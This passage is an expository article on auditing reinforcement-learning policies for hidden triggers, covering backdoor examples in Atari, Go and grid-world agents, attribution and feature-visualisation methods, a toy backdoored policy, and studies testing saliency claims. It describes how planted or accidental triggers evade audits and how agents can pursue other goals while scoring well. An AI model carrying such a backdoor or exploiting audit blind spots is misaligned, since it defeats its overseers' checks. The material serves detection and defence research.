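# Can attribution and feature-visualisation methods audit learned policies for rare hidden triggers?

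## Hidden triggers, attribution and feature visualisation

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by reward. The agent acts in an environment such as a video game or a simulated road, receives a numerical reward after each action, and gradually changes to collect more of it. Training produces a policy, a function that maps what the agent observes to a probability for each action. A neural network usually computes the policy, and nobody can simply read from the network's weights what the agent will do in an untested situation.

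A policy may pass every test and still respond badly to a rare input that nobody thought to try, either because someone planted the response or because it arose by accident in training. Two kinds of interpretability tool might help an auditor find such behaviour. Attribution scores each part of an input by how much it contributed to an output. Feature visualisation shows what kind of input a unit or an output of the network responds to. Much of the early work on both aimed to understand the ordinary behaviour of image classifiers, and it is not obvious that either would work on behaviour that ordinary inputs never trigger.

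### Policies, episodes and values

An agent's experience comes in episodes, each a single run from start to end. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun, a platform game in which the character starts on the far left of a level and a coin lies on the far right. An episode ends when the character dies, when it takes the coin, or after 1,000 time steps. The only reward is for taking the coin.

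The rewards of an episode add up to its return, and a value function estimates the return before it has come in. As Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, defines it, the value V(s) of a state s is the expected return of an agent that starts in s and follows its policy from there:

V(s) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ]

The r's are the rewards at successive time steps, and the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. A companion function, Q(s, a), gives the value of taking action a first and following the policy afterwards. An auditor may well receive the policy without either function. In *PolicyGuard*, a defence for agents already in use, Guo and Huang (2026) assume that a defender typically cannot access the value network.

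### Planted and accidental triggers

A trigger is an input pattern, rare or absent in normal use, that makes a policy or other model behave in a markedly different way. If someone planted the trigger and its response on purpose, the two together form a backdoor, or trojan. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) adds the condition that makes backdoors hard to catch: without the trigger the model has to behave normally, or routine testing would expose the attack. Guo and Huang put the idea in a single line:

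policy(s) = fail(s) if s contains the trigger, win(s) otherwise

Here "win" is a well-trained policy and "fail" is one that loses the game. The line describes differences in behaviour, not network structure, since one network with one set of weights produces both. It also assumes that the response is a failure. Ashcraft and Karra (2021), in *Poisoning Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with In-Distribution Triggers*, require only that the agent switch to a different goal. This broader definition matters in practice. According to *BehaviorGuard* (2026), several existing defences for agents depend on unusual rewards. They could miss a triggered agent that pursued another goal while still scoring well.

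A trigger planted in an agent can be as simple as a small patch on the screen, but it can also be an opponent's movements or an arrangement of ordinary objects. Ashcraft and Karra greyed out the top left corner of the screen in the Atari game Boxing. Their agent averaged a score of 52 in ordinary play and −60 with the corner grey. In two-player games, the trigger can be an odd movement by the opponent. Guo, Li and colleagues (2022), in *PolicyCleanse*, illustrate this with two simulated humanoids. The blue one wins until the red one performs a particular sequence of moves, and then the blue one falls over. That trigger is spread over time, so no single frame has to contain it. Ashcraft and Karra also built a grid world in which the agent must find the gap in a river of lava, with three extra lava squares nearby. When the extra squares form a cross or a T with the river, the agent walks into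 the lava. It reached its goal in 97 of 100 test episodes without the cross, and went to the cross in 94 of 100 episodes with it.

Ashcraft and Karra call the lava cross an in-distribution trigger, because the environment can produce the pattern on its own, and the grey corner a simple trigger, because the game would never produce it. Vyas, Hicks and Mavroudis (2024) later used the term "in-distribution" more loosely in *Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors in the Neural Activation Space*. They count a missing tile in the wall of the game Breakout as in-distribution, although they say the game's mechanics rule it out in practice. Under either usage, an in-distribution trigger does not look out of place, so an auditor who scans the screen for foreign objects will miss it.

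Triggers also arise without an attacker. Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, searched 56 normally trained models, most of them for images or text, and found 315 patterns that work like planted triggers. In one image classifier, a patch covering 0.9% of the picture sent 93.82% of the validation images to a single wrong class. In a model that sorts reviews into positive and negative, adding the word "tomatoes" could flip the predicted label for 90% of the test samples. The paper calls these patterns "natural backdoors", though "accidental triggers" is a plainer name. Existing scanners, designed for planted triggers, found at most 65 of these patterns.

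Agents have accidental triggers too. The Go program KataGo plays far above human level, yet it blunders when its own stones form a closed ring around an opponent's group. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) trained a version of KataGo against new attacks for nine rounds. They then trained a new attacker with less than 5% of the computing power used for the defended program. The attacker won 81% of its games against that program, again using a ring.

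CoinRun is harder to classify. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes agents trained on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the coin is somewhere else, such an agent can miss it and run on to the end of the level. Its designers would call that a fault, but the agent is heading right as it always did. Moving the coin exposes this existing behaviour rather than activating a separate one, so an auditor who searches for a trigger mechanism may find none.

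### Four tasks and three situations

"Finding the trigger" can mean any of four things:

- *Detection* is telling that a model contains a hidden trigger at all.
- *Recovery* is stating what the trigger is.
- *Flagging* is telling which inputs set the trigger off.
- *Localisation* is marking where the trigger lies in an input that contains it.

Success at one of these tasks does not guarantee success at another. Detection may establish only that a trigger is present. A method can flag the right moments without showing its user what set it off. Guo and Huang's method, for instance, scores each time step as it arrives by how far it departs from the agent's record in normal play. Localisation starts with an input that contains the trigger, so the auditor must already have what is hardest to get.

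A recovered trigger may not be the one the attacker planted. *Plan2Cleanse* (2026) searches, in a two-player game, for the sequence of opponent's moves that minimises the suspect agent's expected return, and accepts as a trigger any sequence that leads to a low return. This definition is sensible when there is no true trigger to compare with, but the search may end on an accidental weakness or a substitute for the planted pattern. Substitutes are not hard to find in image classifiers. *Poisoned classifiers are not only backdoored, they are fundamentally broken* (2020) gives a procedure for constructing several working alternatives without the original trigger or the training data. Finding a substitute is enough to show that something is wrong with the model, but it is poor evidence of what the attacker intended.

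*Auditing Visualizations* (Denain and Steinhardt, 2022) uses "localize" to mean identifying the inputs on which a model behaves abnormally, which is called flagging above. Its localisation scores therefore do not measure whether a heat map marks the right pixels.

The difficulty of each task depends on what the auditor has. Often this is the weights plus a clean environment, in which the trigger never appears. Vyas and colleagues consider an end user who receives a trained agent, can inspect its weights and run it in the original environment, and does not know whether a trigger exists or what it looks like. *BIRD* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2023) also works in a clean environment without knowledge of the attack. A better-equipped auditor has the weights plus episodes in which the trigger fired, perhaps recordings of an agent that failed for no visible reason. Key-feature methods, which pick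 the few input features or time steps that are enough to explain a result, suit this case, and *SHINE* (Yuan, Guo and colleagues) uses explanations of this sort to identify triggers. An auditor who has only downloaded a network has just the weights.

In one variant, Guo and Huang give the auditor only the clean environment and withhold the weights, which rules out any method that needs the network's gradients. For attribution, though, the main distinction is whether the auditor has triggered episodes, because the trigger is somewhere in that data and absent from data collected in a clean environment.

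### Three attribution methods

Here f(x) is the output under study, and x₁, x₂, … are the parts of the input x. In a classifier, f might be the score of one class; in a policy, it might be the score of one action or the difference between the scores of two. An attribution assigns a number to each xᵢ. When the parts are the pixels of an image, a heat map of these numbers is called a saliency map.

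Gradient saliency uses the size of the derivative:

Sᵢ(x) = |∂f(x)/∂xᵢ|

*Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) motivates gradient saliency maps by analogy with a linear model, where the weight on a pixel measures the pixel's importance. Close to any given image, a deep network is approximately linear, and the derivatives are its local weights. A small change to a pixel with a large derivative therefore moves the score a lot. A colour pixel has three derivatives, and the paper uses the largest in magnitude. A single backward pass yields the whole map. The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) still gives this definition and warns that the raw maps tend to be noisy. Grad-CAM, a common alternative, produces less noisy maps at lower resolution. It averages the gradient over each channel of a late layer, weights the channels by those averages,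 and keeps the positive part of their sum.

Occlusion dispenses with derivatives. It covers part of the input and measures what happens:

Oᵢ(x) = f(x) − f(x with part i set to a reference value)

Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, moved a grey square across photographs and recorded the classifier's output at each position. In a picture of a Pomeranian with a ball, covering the dog's face changed the most probable label to "tennis ball". The method only requires running the model once per position, so an auditor can use it without access to the weights. However, the auditor has to choose a reference value to replace the covered pixels. Zeiler and Fergus used grey, and a later variant for game-playing agents uses a local blur.

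Integrated gradients answer a defect in the plain gradient. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, illustrate the defect with the function f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x), which climbs from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and is flat from there on. At x = 2 the derivative is zero, so gradient saliency gives x no credit, although x is the only reason the output is 1 and not 0. Their remedy is to choose a baseline input x′, walk in a straight line from x′ to x, and accumulate the gradients on the way:

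IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

For the flat function, with baseline 0, the derivative is 1 over the first half of the path from the baseline to the input and 0 over the second half, so the integral is ½. Multiplying this by the change in x, which is 2, gives x an attribution of 1, the full change in the function's output. In practice, 20 to 300 gradient evaluations approximate the integral, and the usual baseline for images is a black image.

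Integrated gradients satisfy completeness, meaning that the scores of all the parts of the input add up to f(x) − f(x′), the difference between the network's outputs on the input x and the baseline x′. The scores account only for this difference, not for everything the network can do. If the trigger appears neither in the input nor anywhere on the line from the baseline to the input, its effect is not part of the difference and no score will include it.

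### Two kinds of feature visualisation

All three methods explain a given input, whereas feature visualisation supplies its own inputs in one of two ways.

The optimisation approach holds the network's weights fixed and adjusts the input, step by step along the gradient, until the chosen unit, direction or output responds strongly. Simonyan and colleagues solved

maximise f(x) − λ‖x‖² over all inputs x

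where the penalty λ‖x‖² keeps pixel values from running away. They started from an all-zero image. Nothing in the search requires an environment or a dataset, so this is a method for the auditor who has the weights alone.

*Feature Visualization* (2017) reports that an unconstrained search for images that excite a unit ends in noise and fine repetitive patterns that don't resemble anything a person could name. Practical versions therefore constrain the search by blurring the image, jittering it between steps, or keeping it close to a learned model of natural pictures. These constraints make the results easier to recognise, but they can also hinder an audit, because a planted trigger may itself be an unnatural pattern, and a search that stays near natural pictures will tend to steer away from it.

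The alternative is to collect dataset examples by running the network over many existing inputs and keeping the ones that activate the unit most. Zeiler and Fergus showed the nine strongest for each feature they displayed. Such examples are realistic and show the variety of things a unit responds to, whereas optimisation generally gives one extreme case. However, *Feature Visualization* points out that they do not separate what causes a response from what merely tends to accompany the cause. Dataset examples also cannot show a trigger that none of the collected inputs contain.

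### A policy with three inputs

A toy case makes the difference between these methods concrete. Suppose a policy observes three numbers between 0 and 1 and moves right when

f = 2a − b − 20·max(0, c − 0.8)

is positive, and left otherwise. The inputs a and b are the ordinary business of the game. The input c is the brightness of a corner pixel that never rises above 0.8 in normal play. The term max(0, c − 0.8) is a hidden unit of the commonest type, a rectified linear unit or ReLU, which outputs zero until its input turns positive. It is the whole backdoor.

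On the clean input (1, 0.5, 0.2), the hidden unit is off, f is 2 − 0.5 = 1.5, and the agent moves right. Raising c to 1 raises the unit's activation to 0.2, which subtracts 20 × 0.2 = 4 from f, so f is −2.5 and the agent moves left. The table gives the signed scores for a, b and c, in that order. Zero is the reference value for occlusion and the baseline for integrated gradients.

| Method | Clean input (1, 0.5, 0.2) | Triggered input (1, 0.5, 1) |
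|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 2, −1, 0 | 2, −1, −20 |
| Occlusion to zero | 2, −0.5, 0 | 2, −0.5, −4 |
| Integrated gradients from zero | 2, −0.5, 0 | 2, −0.5, −4 |

On the clean input, every method gives c a score of zero. The gradient is zero because the hidden unit stays off when c moves slightly away from 0.2. Occlusion lowers c from 0.2 to 0, and the unit is off at both values. Integrated gradients vary c from 0 to 0.2, and the gradient with respect to c is zero along the whole path. Their scores add up to 1.5, as completeness requires, and the backdoor contributes nothing to that sum. These scores are correct, because c contributes nothing on this input. An explanation can therefore be faithful to what the policy is doing now and still leave out what it would do if c were 1.

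On the triggered input all three methods expose c at once. The gradient of −20 dwarfs the other two. Setting c to zero brings f back from −2.5 to 1.5, a difference of −4. Along the path of integrated gradients c is idle for the first four fifths and has slope −20 for the last fifth, which again makes −4. (Occlusion and integrated gradients agree here because each input acts on f separately; in a network where inputs interact they generally would not.)

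In this example, attribution can detect the trigger on clean data if the auditor chooses a different reference value. If the auditor occludes c by setting it to 1 instead of 0, f drops from 1.5 to −2.5 and c receives a score of 4 on a clean input. Integrated gradients from a baseline of all ones also give c a score of 4. In both cases, however, the auditor has inserted the trigger by choosing that reference value. An auditor could insert a single bright pixel by happening to choose white rather than black, but choosing a background colour would not produce a lava cross or an opponent's sequence of moves.

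Feature visualisation can find the trigger without triggered data if it maximises the hidden unit's pre-activation, c − 0.8, rather than its output. At the clean input the ReLU is off, so the output has zero gradient and the search cannot move. The pre-activation has slope 1 in c everywhere, so the search raises c to 1, and feeding that value to the policy shows the action flip. However, with a penalty weight of λ = 1, the best value of c is 0.5, which is too low to turn the unit on, so the auditor would see which input the unit responds to but would not see the trigger work.

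Maximising the action itself is less reliable. Suppose the auditor starts from the clean input and searches for one that makes the agent go left. The search lowers a, raises b and leaves c unchanged, ending at (0, 1, 0.2), where going left is ordinary behaviour. A random starting point does better only if c starts above 0.8, which happens in one start in five. If the trigger needed ten such pixels to be bright at once, only about one start in ten million would do better.

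In a real network, no label marks the hidden unit that carries the trigger, and there may be no such unit. Single units often respond to several unrelated things, and *Feature Visualization* shows one that responds to two kinds of animal face and to car bodies. A trigger may be spread across many units that also serve normal play, which makes it harder to isolate but also more likely to affect ordinary behaviour. Smoothing the sharp corner of the ReLU is enough to show this effect. With a softplus of sharpness 10, the gradient on c at the clean input becomes about −0.05 instead of zero. This is a trace of the trigger, but it is so small next to the 2 and the −1 that few auditors would investigate it.

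Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether clean inputs carry a usable trace of a trigger, and the answer can depend on the method. Denain and Steinhardt compared six backdoored image classifiers with normal ones, using ordinary photographs. Integrated gradients distinguished one of the six from the normal models, while caricatures distinguished all six. Caricatures are a form of feature visualisation that optimises an image to reproduce a layer's response to a given photograph.

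## Atari agents: what saliency maps showed and how the claims were tested

Much of the work on saliency maps for learned policies uses Atari 2600 games, the usual test bed for agents that learn from pixels, because the screens are small, the rules are simple, and researchers can replay or alter a game at will. The agents in this work have no backdoors, but an auditor looking for one would read the same kind of map, so it matters whether a bright region on the map is good evidence of how a policy works.

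### Blurring part of the screen

Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, found gradient saliency maps of these agents hard to interpret. They reasoned that a gradient may describe a change to the pixels that would never occur in the game. Moving a grey square across the image, as Zeiler and Fergus did with photographs, has a different drawback because it adds edges and a colour that were not there. Blurring a small region removes detail and adds very little.

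Let I be the current frame and (i, j) a position on the screen. The altered frame is

Φ(I, i, j) = I ⊙ (1 − M) + A ⊙ M

where A is a blurred copy of the whole frame and ⊙ multiplies two images pixel by pixel. M is a soft round spot centred on (i, j), a two-dimensional Gaussian with a standard deviation of 5 pixels. At the centre of the spot the blurred copy replaces the original, and far from it nothing changes. If the ball in Pong is at (i, j), the blur smears it out, and the network has less information about where the ball is.

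Each agent's network has two outputs, a policy and an estimate V of the value of the current state. Each output gets its own map:

S_π(i, j) = ½ ‖π_u(I) − π_u(Φ(I, i, j))‖²

S_V(i, j) = ½ (V(I) − V(Φ(I, i, j)))²

Here π_u(I) is the list of raw scores, one per action. Softmax turns these into probabilities by exponentiating each score and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Greydanus and colleagues used the raw scores because they gave sharper maps than the probabilities. They computed saliency at every fifth pixel in each direction, which takes 256 blurred copies of an 80 × 80 frame. They usually drew the policy map in blue and the value map in red.

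The policy formula sums the squared changes in the scores of all the actions, so a bright spot does not show which action the region supports. Suppose the scores for left, right and fire are 1, 2 and 0.5. A blur that lowers "right" from 2 to 1 gets a saliency of 0.5. A blur that raises "fire" from 0.5 to 1.5 also gets 0.5, although "right" is still the top choice. A blur that adds 1 to all three scores gets 1.5, but it does not change the action probabilities, because softmax depends only on the differences between scores.

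These networks also have a memory, but the method blurs only the current frame. If the network can compute the ball's position from earlier frames, the ball may get a low score even though the policy depends on it. A trigger spread over time, such as an opponent's sequence of moves, raises the same problem, because blurring the last move leaves the memory of the others intact.

Greydanus and colleagues trained agents to play Pong, Breakout and Space Invaders better than human players and watched saliency videos of their games. The Pong agent beat the built-in opponent more than 95% of the time, often with a shot that the opponent could not return. While the agent lined up this shot, the saliency map highlighted the agent's paddle and hardly anything else, not even the ball. The team concluded that the agent had learned a fixed routine that exploits the game's predictability. In Breakout,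 where the player breaks bricks with a ball, strong agents often knock a tunnel through one side of the brick wall so that the ball rebounds above the wall. The value map lit up at the far left of the wall shortly before the tunnel opened and stayed bright for about 70 frames, which Greydanus and colleagues described as a "tunneling mode". Both interpretations are reasonable, but the videos alone could not have disproved them.

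### The hint-pixel experiment

One experiment in the same paper did have a known answer. Greydanus and colleagues added a few "hint pixels" to the top of every frame and trained two groups of agents by imitation to predict a strong expert agent's actions from the frames. For the first group, the lit pixel showed the action the expert considered best, so these agents could read off the hint. The control group saw random values in the hint pixels and had to use the game itself. After 3 million frames of training, every agent scored at or above human level, and the experimenters could not tell the two groups apart by watching them play.

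The saliency maps distinguished the hint-trained agents from the control agents in all three games. The maps were bright at the hint pixels for agents trained with useful hints, and on the game objects for the control agents.

Greydanus and colleagues tested whether the maps would help non-experts by showing 31 students videos of two Breakout agents, one from each group, first without saliency maps and then with them. The students had to say which agent had the more robust strategy.

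| Answer | Video alone | Video with saliency map |
|---|---|---|
| Control agent (correct) | 35.5% | 58.1% |
| Agent that used the hints | 48.4% | 25.8% |
| Can't tell | 16.1% | 16.1% |

The number of correct answers rose from 11 to 18 out of 31. When asked separately what the hint-using agent relied on, 67.7% of students named the ball after seeing only the video, and the same share named the hint pixels after seeing the saliency map. Some still chose the ball, because the map marked both in certain frames. The improvement is large for such a simple aid, but every student saw the plain videos first, so seeing the same play twice may account for some of it.

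This was an unusually easy case for an auditor, though, because the hint was on screen in every frame and the students had a normal agent to compare with. In an earlier workshop version of the paper, Greydanus and colleagues call the example contrived. The maps did locate the hint, but if it had appeared in only one frame in ten thousand, a short video of ordinary play would almost certainly not have included it.

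Two later user studies suggest that people's ability to spot a flawed agent depends heavily on the kind of explanation they see. *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning* (2021) compared a normal Space Invaders agent with one that could not see its own ship. Instead of heat maps, it used generated screens, each a real frame altered slightly so that the agent would choose a different action. Of 30 participants, 17 picked out the flawed agent from video alone and 27 did so after seeing the generated screens. None could name the flaw beforehand, and 60% could afterwards. A second group of 30 saw real frames from recorded play instead, and the number of correct answers fell from 19 to 14.

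In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019), participants saw saliency maps, bars showing the rewards the agent expected, both, or neither. Eight people noticed a fault in the agent's value estimates, an excessive caution described in the study as "paranoia". All eight had seen the reward bars, so nobody noticed the fault from saliency maps alone. However, participants who saw maps were more likely to notice how the agent's behaviour changed when it was about to die.

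### Forty-six claims, three with further experiments

Outside the hint-pixel experiment, researchers seldom had a known answer to check a saliency map against. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) reviewed 90 papers and found that 11 of them made claims about agents based on saliency maps, 46 claims in total. All 46 interpreted bright regions as what the agent was focusing on, and 40 also explained the agent's behaviour. Only three had further experimental support.

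Only three of the 46 claims were tested with experiments that could have disproved them, and these experiments were simple. In the submarine game Seaquest, researchers suspected that an agent had not learned to surface when its oxygen ran low, so they let it play several more games and found that suffocation was its main cause of death. Another team thought that a Ms. Pac-Man agent had memorised its route. They put an extra pellet beside the route, and the agent went past without eating it. The same team turned a triangular formation of enemies upside down in Space Invaders, and the agent kept shooting from the left as before and failed to clear them.

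Eight of the 46 claims come from Greydanus and colleagues, including those about the Pong shot and the Breakout tunnel, and none of the eight had a separate test. Some other claims in the survey would be hard to test, such as that one agent notices a diver but misunderstands it as an enemy, or that another "celebrates in advance" when it is close to its goal. Atrey and colleagues object that no obvious experiment could show whether an agent had "misunderstood" something. They also point out that people learn games by sorting objects into classes and inferring how those objects affect one another. Researchers therefore tend to assume that a bright patch over a ball shows that the network has a concept of a ball.

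### Changing the game instead of the picture

An Atari game has an internal state, which includes the position of the ball, the remaining bricks and the score. The console draws a picture from that state, and the agent's network turns the picture into action scores. Blurring changes the picture but not the state, which produces an image the console would never draw. The network was not trained on such images, so its response to one may reveal little about how it handles real situations. Blurring also leaves objects where they are, so blurring a tunnel on one side of the wall does not test a claim about what the agent does when a tunnel opens on the other side.

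Atrey and colleagues therefore changed the game's state and had the game render the new frame. They used Toybox, a reimplementation of several Atari games that lets an experimenter set the game's variables directly. An intervention on the state should leave the concept under test intact. For example, reflecting the Breakout wall from left to right changes the state but preserves the tunnel. Moving the player's character may change several relevant things at once, making it impossible to tell which of them caused the result. Atrey and colleagues call this a "fat-hand" intervention.

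They also propose a standard form for claims, so that each claim makes a prediction:

{concepts X} are salient ⟹ the agent has learned {representation R}, resulting in {behaviour B}

If the agent has learned to represent X as claimed, X should stay about as salient in any altered game where it plays the same role. An experimenter can test this by making such alterations and averaging the saliency over a box around X. A substantial change in that average counts against the claim. This is still an indirect test of behaviour B, because it measures the saliency map rather than the agent's actions, and because a network might use the same concept with different strength in different places.

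For the case studies, Atrey and colleagues trained their own agents on Breakout and Amidar. They computed three kinds of map for each agent: gradient saliency, the blur-based method, and object saliency, which finds whole objects on the screen and paints over them with the background colour.

### Breakout tunnels

The first claim was that the bricks are salient because the agent has learned to recognise a partly finished tunnel, and that it moves the paddle to send the ball there. In an ordinary frame, the blur-based map is bright around the gap in the wall. When Atrey and colleagues reflected the wall, moving the gap to the opposite side, the bright pattern did not reappear around it. It did not reappear when they reflected the ball and paddle as well.

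They then slid the wall sideways. The tunnel became less salient when it moved left and more salient when it moved right. The paddle was on the right, so its closeness to the tunnel might have explained this. They repeated the test with the ball and paddle at the far left, and saliency still depended on location. This suggests that the brightness they had seen at tunnels was at least partly a response to that part of the screen.

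This undermines the map as evidence that the agent aims at tunnels in general. It does not prove that the agent never aims at them, because the study did not track where the agent sent the ball after the change. The agent may have learned to use tunnels on only one side, which would be unsurprising if it always dug them there during training. The study also did not test the agent that Greydanus and colleagues had described, whose network had a memory.

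### The score in Amidar

In Amidar, a game that resembles Pac-Man, the player has to cover a network of passages while avoiding enemies, and the screen displays the current score. Atrey and colleagues noticed that the displayed score was often as salient as the player's character. The agent may have used the score to track its progress along its route. Amidar is deterministic, so an agent that repeats the same moves sees the same scores at the same points.

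To test this, they changed the displayed number in four ways and ran 50 samples of the first 1,000 time steps. For each kind of change, they measured how much the reward and the saliency of the score differed from the original run, and the correlation between these two differences. The correlations below are for object saliency.

| Change to the displayed score | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Reset to 0 every 5 to 20 steps | 0.274 |
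| Replaced by a random number every 5 to 20 steps | 0.142 |
| Fixed at one number for the whole game | 0.041 |
| Started at 3,000 and counted down | 0.119 |

All four changes reduced the reward, by different amounts, mostly because the agent died early. The saliency of the score still stayed very close to its original course. According to the paper's main text, all but one of the correlations are statistically insignificant, but according to the p-values in its appendix, only the one for the fixed score is. This discrepancy hardly affects the conclusion, because even a correlation of 0.274 accounts for less than 8% of the variance. The blur-based maps did worse, with correlations between −0.10 and −0.02, and the correlations for the gradient maps did not exceed 0.29.

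The saliency map correctly showed that the score influenced the policy, since changing the score harmed the agent's play. Few people would have guessed this from the rules of the game. But the map did not show how a different score would affect the agent. It was bright while the agent played well and stayed about as bright when a false score was leading the agent to an early death.

That is a serious problem for an audit, because similar maps can accompany very different behaviour. Suppose someone had trained an Amidar agent to walk into an enemy whenever the score ended in 7. The score would be bright in clean frames, where an auditor might attribute it to a harmless habit, and it could be just as bright in the triggered ones. An auditor who recorded maps during normal play and watched for changes might get no warning. In the Breakout study, the map changed although the situation was essentially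 the same to a human player, so watching for changes could also cause false alarms.

### Enemies in Amidar

The third claim was that enemies become salient when they are close, because the agent has learned to identify nearby enemies and avoid them. Atrey and colleagues had formed this impression by watching the maps. To test it, they first recorded the distance and saliency of each of the five enemies over 1,000 frames, without changing the game. With object saliency, the two were almost unrelated. They then moved enemies nearer to the player or further away. The correlations lay between −0.063 and 0.039, and none was statistically significant.

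In the blur-based maps of recorded play, all five enemies were somewhat more salient when they were nearer, with correlations between distance and saliency from −0.19 to −0.32. These correlations are in the direction the claim predicts and are unlikely to be due to chance, although Atrey and colleagues dismiss them as weak. After the experimenters moved the enemies, only one of the five still showed a detectable effect, with a correlation of −0.126. Much of the original pattern must therefore have come from something correlated with distance in normal play, which no one could have discovered from the recordings alone.

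An agent can avoid enemies even if its behaviour doesn't depend on their distance, because in a deterministic game it can memorise a safe route and seldom need to react to anything. If this agent did so, the claim was wrong about how it survived, even though it did avoid its enemies.

### A sensible map over a shortcut

A later finding in Pong is a clearer example of a misleading map because the researchers measured the agent's performance. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, trained agents whose decisions pass through a list of named objects and relations and end in a readable decision tree. The tree for Pong selected moves using the vertical distance between the two paddles and made little use of the ball. The game programs the opponent's paddle to follow the ball with a short delay, and the correlation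 between the heights of the ball and that paddle is above 99%. An agent can therefore reach the right position by following the opponent's paddle.

Delfosse and colleagues then tested ordinary deep networks on a version of Pong in which the opponent still plays but is invisible. Scores fell to the level of random play, even though such agents' saliency maps in the normal game had highlighted the ball and both paddles, the objects a human player would watch. Saulières describes a study in which agents' saliency maps grew more similar to records of human gaze during training. That similarity is no safeguard here, because the Pong maps would probably have shown it too.

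The collapse might partly reflect how unusual an invisible opponent is as an input. A better-controlled variant keeps the opponent visible but makes it stand still while the ball approaches the agent. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) reports that performance also drops when the opponent's behaviour changes. The saliency map had marked the opponent's paddle but did not show that the agent was using it as a proxy for the ball.

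Blüml and colleagues extended this kind of test to more than 224 game variations, most of them meant to make the game easier, which they produced by editing the console's memory during play. In Freeway, where a chicken has to cross a busy road, one variation stops all the cars. They compared people and agents on 15 games with one variation each. The human players improved on 13 of the 15, while IMPALA, the deep agent that coped best, lost more than half of its performance on 10. The researchers found these failures by choosing what to change in each game. An auditor with only a clean environment doesn't know which changes would reveal a hidden trigger.

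### What a saliency map can answer

Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are exploratory tools, not explanatory ones. A map can suggest a hypothesis about an agent, but confirming it takes other evidence, preferably from an experiment. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) still describes the use of saliency maps on agents as primarily exploratory.

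Greydanus and colleagues used saliency maps to explore why their Ms. Pac-Man agent played badly. The maps showed no response to the ghosts that the agent was supposed to avoid, so the researchers examined the reward function and found that being caught by a ghost carried no penalty. This gave them a plausible explanation that they could check.

A blur-based saliency map directly measures only how much the network's output changes when part of a particular frame is blurred. This can expose an unexpected dependence, such as the one on the displayed score. If a trigger has already fired in an episode, the map may also help narrow down where on the screen the cause lies. It does not show how the agent would respond if the same part of the screen contained something else.

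Saliency maps are still difficult to check because nobody has an independent account of what a trained network computes. Maier, Bayer and Krauss (2026) observe in *A Differentiable Atari VCS* that Greydanus and colleagues verified their maps only where they had inserted the important feature themselves. Maier and colleagues responded by rebuilding the Atari console as a program that supports gradient methods and reproduces all 64 supported games exactly. Researchers can now compare an attribution with the known workings of the console, but the agent that plays on it is still a trained network whose workings are unknown.

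### Maps for a single action

Later methods correct some faults of the blur-based score. Puri, Verma and colleagues (2019), in *Explain Your Move*, designed SARFA (Specific and Relevant Feature Attribution) to explain one chosen action instead of the whole list. It starts from the action values Q(s, a) and converts them to shares with softmax. Let Δp be the fall in the chosen action's share when part of the input is removed. Let D be the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much the shares of the remaining actions change relative to one another, and let K = 1/(1 + D). The saliency is the harmonic mean of the two:

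S = 2KΔp / (K + Δp)

A region scores highly only if removing it specifically hurts the chosen action and leaves the balance among the other actions mostly unchanged. If we treat the earlier scores for left, right and fire as action values, with "right" as the chosen action, lowering "right" by 1 now scores 0.39, raising "fire" by 1 scores 0.21, and raising all three by 1 scores zero. The blur-based formula gave 0.5, 0.5 and 1.5 for the same changes.

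Puri and colleagues gave 15 chess puzzles to 40 players, who solved 72% of them with SARFA maps, 57% with no map and 41% with maps scored by Greydanus and colleagues' method. For Atari, their evidence is example frames. In *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, Huber, Limmer and André (2021) supported the criticism of the blur-based score with a test that randomises the network's layers. They found SARFA the best of five methods for explaining the choice of action, but none of the SARFA maps they looked at marked the in-game score, which the other methods regularly marked. A more focused map may therefore omit the kind of clue that led to the discovery in Amidar.

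SARFA still works by removing things from the input, so it cannot show the importance of something absent, such as an empty square in chess. Puri and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest adding pieces to the board as future work. Adding objects to clean Atari frames could set off a hidden trigger, but only if someone happened to choose the right objects.

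## CoinRun: reading a policy through its object features

The Atari saliency maps show where on the screen the network responded to something, but not what it responded to. In 2020, a team of interpretability researchers tried to identify what an agent that plays CoinRun responds to. They divided the activity of one hidden layer into features, worked out what kind of object each feature responds to, and measured how much each contributes to the network's outputs. They then removed two of the features to test whether the agent's play changed as they had predicted from their interpretation.

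### The game and the network

CoinRun generates its levels at random, so an agent trained on many of them cannot rely on a memorised route. The path to the coin contains stationary buzzsaws, enemies that walk left and right, boxes to stand on, and chasms with lava at the bottom. At each time step the agent receives one 64 × 64 colour image and chooses one of nine actions. It has no memory of earlier images, so the game shows the agent's horizontal and vertical speed as shades of grey in two small squares in the top left corner.

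The network has five convolutional layers that each apply a set of small filters at every position in the image. The outputs of one filter at all positions form a channel. Dense layers follow, and the last one has ten outputs, which are a score for each action and a value estimate. Only the coin earns a reward, so the value is in effect an estimate of the probability that the agent will finish the level, with a small discount for time. The team trained the network for about 2 billion time steps.

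### From channels to named objects

The analysis concentrates on the third convolutional layer, which has 32 channels, because the team found it much harder to interpret the others. Let A(x) be the activations of this layer on frame x, and let F be the rest of the network, so that the value is V(x) = F(A(x)). The team applied integrated gradients to these activations instead of to the pixels, with all activations at zero as the baseline:

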